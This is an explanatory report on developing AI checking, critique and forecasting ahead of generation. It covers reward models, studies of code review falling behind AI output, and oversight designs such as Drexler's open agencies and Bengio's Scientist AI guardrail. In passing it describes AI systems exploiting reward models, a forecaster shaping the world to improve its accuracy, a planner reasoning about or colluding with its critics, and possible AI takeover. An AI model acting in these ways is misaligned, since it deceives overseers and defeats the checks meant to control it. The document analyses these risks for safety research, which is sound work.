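# Advancing AI's ability to check, critique and forecast ahead of its ability to generate

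## What checking, critique, forecasting and generation mean for an AI system

People use AI systems for two broad kinds of work. One is producing something, such as an essay, a program or a business plan. The other is assessing something that already exists, by judging whether it is any good, finding what is wrong with it, checking whether it meets some requirement, or predicting what will happen if someone acts on it. Some researchers in AI safety (the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) argue that developers should advance the second kind of ability ahead of the first. They hope that people will then have trustworthy tools for judging AI systems' plans by the time those plans become too complicated for people to judge alone. Other researchers doubt that the two kinds of ability can be separated so clearly, or that developing the second one early would offer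 much protection.

The everyday words for these abilities overlap, so it is worth going slowly through one example.

### A flood-defence plan

Suppose a city on a tidal river asks an AI system for a plan to protect its riverside districts. The system proposes raising the river wall to 4.5 metres, building two pumping stations behind it, and putting a gate across the harbour mouth. This is generation, which means producing a new answer, plan, program or other artifact in response to a request. It is open-ended generation because many different plans could be good and there is no answer key. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train AI systems, Nathan Lambert (2025) asks two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and contrasts that request with the question of who is president of the United States. The question has a right answer, but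 readers can only say which poem they prefer. A flood plan is closer to the poem, although floods will eventually show how well the plan works.

Now the city gives the plan to a second system, or to the same system in a fresh conversation. If the city asks only whether the plan is flawed, the system answers yes or no. This is discrimination, which means giving a judgment without reasons. Picking the better of two rival plans is also discrimination.

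If the city asks what the flaw is, the output might be that the pumps draw their power from a substation in the flood zone, so they will stop just when the city needs them. This is a critique, a statement in words of a specific flaw. An engineer can check where the substation stands, whereas a bare "yes" would give her little to act on.

Verification also needs a stated standard. Say the city's building code sets the top of the wall at half a metre above the water level that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring in any given year, and hydrologists put that level at 4.1 metres. The top of the wall must then be at 4.6 metres, so a wall at 4.5 metres fails. This standard doesn't cover the substation, so the city could add ten centimetres of concrete and have a plan that passes even though the pumps would still flood.

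Forecasting means giving probabilities for events that people can later observe, such as water coming over the wall at some point in the 25 years after the city builds it. If the chance in any one year is 1 in 250 and the years are independent, the forecast is $1-(249/250)^{25}$, or a little under 10%. Neither 25 dry years nor one flood would show that this forecast was wrong, so people need many forecasts and outcomes to judge how good a forecaster is.

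Here, "checking" covers discrimination, critique, verification and forecasting. It includes forecasting because whether a plan is good depends largely on what would happen if someone carried it out, so judging a plan involves forecasting. The fit is a little awkward, since one can also forecast the weather without judging anybody's work.

### The same tasks as inputs and outputs

We can distinguish these tasks more exactly by listing what goes into each one and what comes out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* for a set of tasks on which they trained language models at OpenAI. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the table below, Q stands for a question or request, A for an answer and C for a critique. The left and middle columns follow the paper's table, and the right column applies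 it to the city.

| Task, as Saunders and colleagues name it | Input → output | The flood plan |
|---|---|---|
| Base task | Q → A | Request → plan |
| Critiqueability | Q, A → yes or no | Does the plan contain flaws? |
| Critique | Q, A → C | "The pumps depend on a substation in the flood zone" |
| Helpfulness | Q, A, C → yes or no | Is the substation objection valid and useful? |
| Conditional refinement | Q, A, C → A | A new plan that moves the substation |
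| Direct refinement | Q, A → A | A better plan, written without any critique to go on |

This report calls the base task "generation" and critiqueability "discrimination". Verification would take a question, an answer and a standard, and return yes or no. Forecasting takes a description of an event and a date, and returns a number between 0 and 1.

The real tasks were more ordinary than flood defence. In one example, the model was asked to summarise the setting of a short story and answered that it was a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the story is set in a video game, and the revised answer placed the kingdom inside *Minecraft*.

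Two details of the set-up make the difference between discrimination and critique easier to see. For the yes-or-no tasks, Saunders and colleagues did not need the model to write anything. They read off the probabilities that it assigned to the words "Yes" and "No" and computed

$$\text{score}=\frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}]+\Pr[\text{No}]}.$$

Discrimination yields a single number, a yes-or-no score. In the critique task, the model had to write an objection every time, even when the answer was perfect, so a fluent critique doesn't prove that anything is wrong. One use of the yes-or-no score is to decide whether to ask for a critique at all.

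The table also shows that writing a critique is itself an act of generation, and sometimes a demanding one, which the phrase "checking ahead of generation" tends to hide. Somebody, or something, has to come up with the substation. "Generator" and "critic" refer to tasks rather than kinds of machine, and one model can do both. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model jointly on the base task and on judging and criticising the answers, so that the critic would know whatever the answerer knew. Advancing critique ahead of generation therefore means improving performance on some rows of the table faster than on others, possibly inside a single model. Whether anyone can do that is a large part of the dispute.

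### How a language model learns to produce and to judge

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run text through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

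Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. Lambert gives the example of one of Meta's large Llama base models, which was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline for a law on internet gambling and the day of the week on which 2009 began.

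Developers train the base model further on examples of questions with good replies so that it learns to answer and then stop. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces many outputs, something scores them, and the training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely.

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often score an output by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code against tests. No such program exists for a flood plan, so developers build a reward model, a model that scores outputs, usually so that another model can learn to score higher. They collect pairs of answers to the same request, have people mark the better answer in each pair, and train the reward model to give that answer the higher score. During RL, the reward model scores outputs in place of people, who could never read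 that many. As Lambert stresses, the score is at best a proxy for what the developers want, and a model trained hard against it can drift towards outputs that score well without being good.

A cheaper option is to instruct an existing language model to act as a judge. Lambert reproduces an influential set of instructions that direct the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length, and the names of the competing assistants, which suggests that these factors tend to sway judges. He reports that such judges tend to score lower on tests of this ability than reward models trained for the purpose.

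The simplest way to use a checker is to choose among a generator's outputs without changing the generator. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs for the same request, scores each with a reward model or some other checker, and keeps the one with the highest score. If four drafts of the flood plan score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the city gets the first. The developer can also train the generator on the winning drafts, a method called rejection sampling. Checkers are therefore already part of the standard methods for improving generators, which matters a good deal to one of the objections.

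The scorer's faults affect which output best-of-n selects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, warns that a larger n can make the result worse, because a wider search is more likely to find an output that exploits the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model gives higher scores to long documents with confident tables, a city using it to choose among a thousand flood plans may well get the longest and most confident one.

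### Sound verifiers and fallible ones

A sound verifier would eliminate that problem. A verifier is a model or program that checks whether outputs are correct, and it is sound if it never accepts a wrong one. The standard example is a proof checker, a program that checks a formally written mathematical proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. Unless the checker has a bug, a developer can use it to search through a million candidate proofs without ever accepting a bad one.

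A sound verifier never accepts work that fails the stated standard, but it can still reject good work. A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Soundness also doesn't ensure that the standard itself is right. A proof checker cannot tell whether the theorem is the one its user had in mind. Likewise, a program that compares the height of the wall in the plans with the height in the building code will never pass a wall that is lower than the code requires, but if the hydrologists' 4.1 metres should have been 4.8, it cannot detect the error.

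A language model's opinion that a plan is adequate is a different kind of check. It can approve a bad plan or reject a good one, and nobody has a list of the ways it fails. Saunders and colleagues used both kinds of check in one paper. For toy problems, such as adding two six-digit numbers, they wrote small programs that determined exactly whether an answer was right and whether a critique had correctly identified the incorrect digit. For summaries of stories and articles, they had only human judgement and scores from models trained to imitate it.

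Most work that people care about can only be checked fallibly, with perhaps a few sound checks for the parts that reduce to arithmetic. People have to judge the rest, and they can't do so once the work is long or difficult enough. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work that is too long or too hard for them to judge unaided. AI critics are one such method. They depend on an assumption, stated by Saunders and colleagues, that evaluating the help is simpler than evaluating the original work. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. A related quantity, the generation-verification gap, is the difference between how well a single model judges answers to a task and how well it produces them.

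### Differential development

The proposal to push checking ahead draws on an older idea about the order in which technologies arrive. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that the world probably cannot prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. He wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to come before biological weapons. He also described a neutral class of developments that help offence and defence equally, and the objection that better checkers make better generators can be framed as a claim that checking belongs in that class. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology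 development*, turned the idea into advice for governments and funders, and added low-risk substitutes, such as low-emission energy, to the technologies to speed up. They say the advice is usable only if someone can both anticipate what a technology will do and change its timing, and they judge that both are sometimes possible. The original version of their paper called the idea a "principle", while the revised version calls it a "consideration" to weigh alongside others. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that applies the idea to AI, mostly favours speeding up beneficial technologies, because this antagonises fewer people and anyone can start without first building a consensus. Here, "differential development" means changing the order in which technologies or individual abilities arrive, so that protective ones come before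 dangerous ones.

Does that recipe suit checking and generation? No definition can settle it. The people who disagree about it mostly disagree about four questions of fact:

1. Is checking easier than generating? With a map, an engineer can confirm in a minute that the substation stands in the flood zone. Confirming that the plan has no other serious flaw could take her longer than writing a plan of her own.
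2. Can developers train checking separately, or does every gain in judging flood plans spill over into writing them?
3. Do AI critics catch what matters? A critic that finds forty small omissions and misses the substation has not helped, and may have done harm if its long list reassures people.
4. Does forecasting turn into planning? A system that can estimate the chance of flooding under any design one cares to describe seems only a short search away from picking the design itself.

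## The view that checking abilities should be advanced first

The people who want checking abilities to arrive early come at the matter from different directions, and few of them use the word "checking". Their arguments fit together into a case with four premises:

1. AI systems produce work faster than people can review it, and the gap is growing.
2. Many of the disasters that advanced AI could cause would be mistakes, which the people responsible would avoid if they saw them coming.
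3. When AI progresses quickly, it matters a great deal which abilities arrive first.
4. People can change the order.

Lukas Finnveden gives the fullest single statement of this view in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), where "epistemics" means the ways in which people and institutions find out what is true. He argues mainly about mistakes and order. Most of the evidence that output is growing faster than the capacity to review it has appeared since he wrote, and nearly all of it comes from software.

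### Output and review in software

Programming teams keep a record of who wrote each change and who reviewed it. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a pull request, and colleagues or automated tools review it before someone merges it into the program.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using the records of 802 developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, and the researchers' preferred estimate is that AI use itself increased submissions by a factor of 1.46.

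Total pull request volume at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

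If worse code had got through, one would expect more reverts (changes that undo an earlier change), but the share of reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues also call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Perhaps reviewers rejected more pull requests or developers abandoned more of them.

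The flat revert rate is hard to interpret. It may mean that AI reviewers caught the faults people used to catch, that the new code had fewer faults, or that it contains faults nobody has found yet. The researchers say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and they claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also studied a single company, which was keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools. So the study shows that human review failed to keep pace, but whether checking as a whole also fell behind depends on how good the AI reviewers are.

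Human attention to public code has thinned in a similar way. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half. Among pull requests with no trace of AI, however, the share reviewed by a human stayed at about 80% throughout. With nearly three times as much code to review, people may have written somewhat more comments in total but spread them far more thinly.

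AI laboratories describe the same pressure in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company concedes that counting lines overstates the real gain. It expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

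A larger study suggests that much of the extra code simply gets stuck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) than they otherwise would have, but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. The researchers explain the shrinkage with a model in which every stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. In its textbook form, with equal weights for simplicity, the formula is

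$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X^{\rho}+\tfrac12 H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

Here $X$ is the output of the earlier stage, $H$ is human effort, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which makes $\rho=-3$. When $X=H=1$, $Y$ is also 1. If $X$ rises to 2.8 and $H$ stays at 1, $Y$ rises only to about 1.24. However large $X$ becomes, $Y$ cannot exceed about 1.26.

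Human effort at the later stages includes deciding what is worth releasing as well as reviewing it, so one can't attribute the whole shortfall to review. The study also excludes software that companies build for internal use and measures quality only indirectly.

Safety depends more on what happens at the bottleneck than on its existence. If code waits until a person has understood it, the result is wasted effort. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the code instead went through with less human attention, which should worry anyone who fears undetected errors.

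Generation does not outpace checking in every field. In software security, Anthropic reports that one of its models, Mythos Preview, found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that defenders are now limited by how fast they can fix flaws rather than how fast they can find them.

### Mistakes that nobody wanted

Finnveden believes that most of the danger from AI comes from "unforced errors", disasters that people cause without wanting to because they underestimate the risk or haven't thought about it. Hardly anyone powerful wants AI systems to seize control from people, or wants humanity to die out, but he thinks that many powerful people underestimate the risk. He writes that his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

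That is one person's estimate of how his own estimate would change, and he gives no calculation to support it. It is also conditional on what people *believe*, which is a stronger condition than having a good forecasting tool. For example, a council can have an excellent flood map and still grant permits to build in the flood zone. Finnveden thinks that politics and self-interest already keep people's beliefs well below the standard that current evidence and technology would allow, and he does not expect this to improve automatically.

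The argument doesn't cover disasters that better foresight alone can't prevent. For example, two companies might both see that they are racing towards something dangerous and carry on because each expects the other to. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore want to accelerate tools for negotiating agreements and confirming that the parties keep them, alongside tools for forecasting and fact-checking. They also want to speed up automated research into AI safety. Much of that research is generation, so their programme is much broader than "checking first".

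### Understanding and building

Finnveden distinguishes understanding, which includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from building, which includes programming, AI research, biological research and robotics. He suspects, but is not confident, that it would be good for AI to be strong at understanding relative to building, because new technologies cause accidents and fall into the wrong hands, and better understanding could reduce both dangers.

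Why should anyone expect to be able to advance one without the other? He gives four differences between them:

- **Feedback.** A builder usually finds out soon whether the thing works. A pump either moves the water or doesn't, while a judgement about how a town will respond to repeated flooding may take decades to prove right or wrong.
- **Precise models.** Engineers can often write down equations that are accurate enough to be useful, which is harder to do for a negotiation between governments.
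- **Modularity.** Someone can design a pump while knowing little outside hydraulics. Understanding tends to require a lot of untidy information from many fields at once.
- **Politics.** People seldom have a partisan stake in how a pump works, but they often have one in whether the district behind it deserves protection, and a good analyst has to correct for that.

Finnveden grants that all four differences have exceptions, and the flood plan includes one. Predicting river levels counts as understanding, yet hydrologists have equations, long records and fresh data after every storm. He claims only that the differences hold often enough for the two kinds of work to need different methods. If so, someone could plausibly improve the methods for understanding in particular, though builders might still find the result useful.

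His distinction between building and understanding also differs from the one between generation and checking. He counts writing a policy as understanding, although it is generation, and programming as building, although it includes checking work such as reviewing pull requests. The two distinctions match best for forecasting and for criticism of plans, strategies and arguments. The difference matters for the overall case because the measurements of output outpacing review come from building, while the argument about unforced errors concerns understanding. These studies didn't count how many policy proposals or strategic plans AI systems write, or how many of them a person reads carefully. Output may well be outpacing review there too, but the software figures don't establish that.

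Finnveden thinks that scalable oversight in particular would favour understanding. Developers can already train AI to program by running its code against tests, so a better way for people to judge the code would add fairly little. Strategy has no such training signal, so a method that lets people judge the work reliably should improve AI more at strategy than at programming.

Poor feedback also makes it hard to tell whether the oversight method works. He proposes starting with questions that resolve quickly and working up to slower ones. Enough questions about tomorrow's news resolve for a model to learn directly from the results. Questions that take between one and twelve months are scarcer, but there should be enough of them to learn which kinds of reasoning and exchange between people and AI systems lead to good forecasts. For questions that take longer than a year, he expects no outcomes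 to train on, so people would have to apply what they learned from the one-to-twelve-month questions. He wants those lessons in a form that people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy work badly", because nobody could judge whether a mysterious prompt of a hundred thousand words would still work on a different kind of question. He would also have a team make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible on the one-to-twelve-month questions, to see whether the people taking the advice notice.

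So far, AI companies have put little of this design into practice. Bodkin and colleagues write that scalable oversight has made progress in limited experiments, but that there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

### Why a small change of order might matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the most commercially attractive applications could arrive perhaps only weeks or months earlier, and neglected ones many months or even years earlier. They don't claim that anyone could bring a valuable application forward by decades. They argue that even the small gains could be important, because AI's abilities change a lot in a short time when progress is rapid. A modest speed-up could then mean that a protective ability arrives before the danger it is meant to address.

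A little arithmetic makes the point clearer, and also shows its limits. Suppose that AI ability in general grows by $r$ units a month, and that a useful checker becomes possible $\Delta$ units after the dangerous ability it should guard against. Left alone, the checker arrives $\Delta/r$ months late. A project that brings it forward by $s$ months gives it a lead of

$$s-\frac{\Delta}{r}.$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 12 units and $s$ is 4 months. If AI progresses at one unit a month, the project cuts the checker's delay from twelve months to eight. At four units a month, the checker arrives one month early instead of three months late. Faster progress makes it easier for the checker to arrive first, but its lead can never exceed the four months that the project gained, and people have to be ready to use it in that time. The gain $s$ may also shrink, because once AI systems do most of the development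 work, a rival could perhaps repeat four months of human effort in days.

Forethought's later article *AI for AI for Epistemics* addresses this last worry and describes how the bottleneck in building epistemic tools moves. Two years earlier, the underlying models were too weak for good tools. Now they could support many useful ones, but too few people will put serious effort into building them. As AI takes over research and development, anyone with a large budget for computing power ("compute") will be able to build strong tools quickly, and the bottlenecks will be compute, users' trust, and ways of telling whether a tool's answers are true.

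Forethought argues that if many abilities are about to arrive close together, somebody has to decide to spend compute early on checking, critique and forecasting, rather than wait until the tools cost less. Eric Drexler's essay *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* makes the same general point that as building things gets easier, the important question becomes what to build first.

Finnveden has two further arguments for starting early, which depend on how people behave rather than on the speed of AI. First, poor judgement can perpetuate itself, because people who reason badly also choose badly among methods of reasoning. Second, people may back a truth-finding method more readily before they know what it will tell them. A political party that believes in its programme should expect a good forecasting system to support that programme, but once the system has contradicted it, the party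 has a reason to oppose the system. Finnveden calls these plausibility arguments, which seems right, since he gives no evidence that early choices of this sort last.

### Ways to bring checking forward

The simplest proposal is to build benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that let developers compare models. Developers compete to do well on a good benchmark, and if a program can score it, they can also use it to train models. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that a prize for better benchmarks may sometimes achieve more than collecting training data directly. When Finnveden wrote, the funder Open Philanthropy was already paying the company FutureSearch to develop tests of forecasting, and the forecasting platform Metaculus was running a series of contests for bots.

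Forecasting benchmarks need many questions, and people write them slowly. Finnveden therefore proposes that one AI system write questions about next month's events, others forecast the answers, and another search the news afterwards and record what happened. The questions could be used to test models or to train them. In 2024, he worried that models might not yet be quite good enough to make this easy.

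Waiting for events is slow too, and one way around it is "past-casting", in which a developer trains a model only on text from before some date, then asks it about what came next. Researchers could test long-range forecasting methods on a model that had seen nothing from the last three years, or even thirty. But websites update old articles, so a page dated 2019 may reveal something that happened in 2021. One research group that Finnveden cites let its system read only a short list of sites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web. A developer could instead train a model on all its text in chronological order and save copies along the way, but this might make the model worse, and the developer has to commit to it before an expensive training run begins. Going back a century would require mostly synthetic text, and the models that write it would have been trained on later events,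 which could leak into the text.

Other methods depend on people. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and policy analysts could grade AI systems' work, and developers could train on the grades. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting examples of mistakes that people have identified, to use in systems that help others avoid big errors. Forethought adds that a group hoping to automate its research later could start recording its internal discussions now, because AI labour may do little to speed up data collection that depends on people doing their work.

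Advancing checking tools also takes money, which increasingly means compute. Forethought wants to build demand for epistemic tools among AI companies, large philanthropic funders and governments before automated development makes strong versions possible. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), goes further. It proposes that if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk, the government would give companies incentives to move compute and talent elsewhere, for instance into running existing models and developing new applications. That would free resources that could go to checking tools, but it wouldn't guarantee that any did.

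### Would the market do it anyway?

Companies already want reliable code, so they will pay for AI systems that check it. The firm that He and colleagues studied put AI reviewers on most of its pull requests within months, without prompting from a safety funder. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. The figure is the company's own and doesn't account for false alarms, but it shows that a leading developer sees commercial value in checking. If companies will pay for this work themselves, other funders need a reason to pay for it too.

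Forethought concedes much of this. Investors may fund the best opportunities first, or withdraw their own money when a charity steps in, so that the charity gains nothing. But it argues that markets can take a year or two to adjust, which may be long enough to matter at a critical moment, and that donors can choose applications with few paying customers.

Finnveden offers two tests for choosing projects. A project should address a problem that more compute won't solve by default, and it should be work that industry isn't already eager to fund. The first test relies on what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, the repeated experience that general methods using large amounts of computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Making AI systems into better agents clearly fails the second test, so he would leave that work to others.

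Applied to the levers, the tests give roughly the following results. The judgements about industry are the shakier ones, since companies' interests change.

| Project | Will more compute solve it by default? | Does industry already have reason to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers for code | Largely, as general models improve | Yes |
| Custom software around a current model, to make it forecast better | Probably, with the next model | Partly |
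| Automatically generated forecasting questions | No, and more compute yields more questions | Probably, for forecasting that customers value |
| Benchmarks for policy and strategic analysis | No, since someone must define good work | Little |
| Models trained only on old data | No, since a developer must plan them in advance | Little |
| Expert marks on AI systems' work | Partly | In profitable fields |
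| Experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth | No, since they need human subjects | Little |

Two of these, expert marks and benchmarks, need some defence. Expert marks are in some tension with the bitter lesson because they are human knowledge, and training on them may soon stop helping stronger models. They should stay useful for longer as a standard for judging AI work in fields that have no other. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. According to Anthropic, models went from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, to nearly perfect ones in two years. Forecasting tests are less prone to this because new events keep supplying new questions.

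The market objection therefore seems right about code review, where the evidence of strain is best, but much weaker about policy, strategy and long-range forecasting. Companies put effort most readily into work whose results they can measure. Market incentives alone could therefore produce excellent checkers for software but poor ones for the decision whether to release it. Finnveden worries about this kind of imbalance in its own right.

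The experiments with human subjects and the models trained on old text rank highest, and delay harms both in a way that it doesn't harm the others. Researchers can rerun a test of an AI system later on an old copy of it, but they can't go back to 2026 to collect forecasts from people who don't yet know what happened in 2027.

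## The view that checking should be kept apart from planning by design

Improving AI's ability to check plans ahead of its ability to write them does not by itself stop one system from writing a plan, approving it and carrying it out. Some researchers therefore want AI systems designed so that whatever writes a plan has no part in approving it. They differ over whether to separate roles or abilities. An accounting firm separates roles when it has one accountant prepare a client's books and another audit them, because either accountant could do the other's job. A carpenter who checks a new shelf with a spirit level relies on a separation of abilities, because the level can show whether the shelf is straight but cannot build one.

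Separate roles last only as long as somebody enforces them, so it matters which kind of separation a design offers.

### Open agencies

Drexler sets his design against what he calls the unitary agent, a single opaque system that has goals, makes plans internally and acts on them. His alternative, the open agency, spreads the work over many systems:

1. People write the goal into a prompt, perhaps with a budget and a rough sketch of what they want.
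2. Several generative models produce a range of plans, most of which end up in the bin.
3. Other models, independent of the ones that wrote the plans, compare and criticise them.
4. People choose a plan with the help of those comparisons.
5. Agents with narrow tasks, deadlines and budgets carry it out in small steps.
6. Independent monitors report on the results, and people revise the plan.

The city with the flood problem might collect thirty drafts from five models. A critic points out the substation, the council picks a draft that avoids it, and an agent orders pumps within a fixed budget. Before paying for the second pumping station, the city checks whether the first one has performed as planned.

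Drexler sees several advantages in keeping checking separate from planning. A plan has to be written out for the agents to follow, so people can usually read it too, and a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Little depends on any single proposal or action, so models that do roughly what people intend most of the time may be good enough.

The open agency separates roles without limiting the abilities of the models that fill them. Drexler notes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles, and the planner and the critic could be the same model with different prompts. The critics do need to be able to spot what is wrong with the planners' best work. If one model plays both parts, the copy that criticises may overlook the substation for the same reason as the copy that planned, which is presumably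 why Drexler asks for critics that are diverse as well as independent.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that dividing up the work avoids the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. He expects that either the separate parts will be too limited to do anything important, or one of them will acquire enough general intelligence to pose the whole problem by itself. Suppose the city wants a barrier of a kind that no engineer knows how to build. A model that can invent one may also be able to reason about the critics who will read its plan, and labelling it a planner would not remove any aims of its own.

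Drexler answers that his argument applies to highly intelligent systems too. It relies on the claim that collusion among several such systems is fragile under conditions he thinks are natural to set up. A planner with bad aims would need the critics to keep quiet, and independent critics would have no stake in its success.

This answers about half of the objection. It explains how the city could use a planner it doesn't trust, as long as the critics understand the plans. But critics far less capable than the planner could approve a harmful plan by mistake, without any collusion.

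### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern machine learning, wants the system that does the judging to have no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would act only by reporting probabilities.

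It has two parts. A world model writes theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. For a question $X$, a possible answer $Y$ and data $D$, the ideal output is an average over all theories $T$:

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(Y\mid X,T),\qquad P(T\mid D)\propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D\mid T).$$

Here $\ell(T)$ is the length of theory $T$ in bits, so each additional bit halves the theory's starting weight. A theory that needed ten extra bits to encode a hidden agenda would start out 1,024 times less likely than the same theory without it. Nobody can compute the full sum, so a neural network has to approximate it.

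The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the records of an old river wall equally well. In one, the core has cracked, and raising the wall gives it an 80% chance of collapsing in the next big storm. In the other, the core is sound and the chance is practically zero. The average of the two predictions is 40%. A network trained in the ordinary way could settle on either theory, so it might report that the wall is safe.

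Scientist AI would also be trained differently from a chatbot, on data that record who claimed what. A contractor's sentence "the core is sound" would become "the contractor wrote that the core is sound", and the system would have to estimate separately whether the core *is* sound. Bengio hopes that it will then learn to explain what people say instead of imitating them. The training also wouldn't reward the system for what happens after people hear its answers. With such a reward, a forecaster could improve its long-run accuracy by making the world easier to predict.

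To use a Scientist AI as a guardrail on another system, a developer would have it examine each action that the other system proposes:

1. The world model lists plausible readings of a safety rule.
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

Suppose an agent operates the harbour gate and plans to keep it shut for three days, under a rule against endangering residents. "Residents" might mean only the people in the riverside districts, or also those in a town upstream, where the river would back up behind the gate. The agent could follow the rule on the narrow reading and still flood the town. The guardrail would block the action because the wider reading is also plausible.

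Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the threshold more exactly. If $p_1$ is the predicted probability of harm when the action goes ahead and $p_0$ the probability when the system abstains, the guardrail blocks the action if

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=1$, an action that raises the risk from 1% to 2% scores about 0.7 and passes, while one that raises it to 20% scores about 3.2 and fails. The rule is strict about small risks, so an action that raises the risk from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand scores 2.3 and fails. It is lenient when the risk is already high. During a storm, an action that raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60% scores 0.4 and passes. People still have to choose $\alpha$ and decide what counts as harm.

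Scientist AI doesn't really separate checking from generating. It writes theories, which is a form of generation, and the 2025 paper also describes a planned component that would invent informative experiments. In the 2026 version, part of the predictor proposes statements that bear on a question, and the predictor then estimates how likely each is to be true. Bengio wants to separate prediction from goals, which is different from separating checking from generating.

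An old objection to question-answering systems therefore applies. Someone could ask the predictor what an expert would do next to keep the riverside dry, carry out the answer, and include the result in the next question. This loop as a whole would pursue a goal, even though the goal appears only in the wording of the question. Comparing forecasts for different actions and taking the action with the best forecast would have the same effect. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility and note that a user could do it by accident. In their design, the predictor would keep no memory between questions, and a second copy could refuse questions or answers that look too risky. They add that no technical measure is enough without laws and treaties.

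LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, keeps the predictor separate from the loop that handles searching and tool use. That loop is written as code that people can audit. This makes the agent easier to inspect, but anyone who writes a different loop could still use the predictor to plan. For safety, the design relies on keeping these roles separate and on a predictor that is supposed to have no motive for breaking the separation.

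#### The 2026 safety argument

The claim about motives is what the 2026 paper tries to support mathematically. Imagine sorting all the predictors that training might produce by how badly they score on the training objective, so that each band contains predictors with similar scores. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ limit how much training can increase that share. Then

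$$\Pr[\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}]\le C\cdot R.$$

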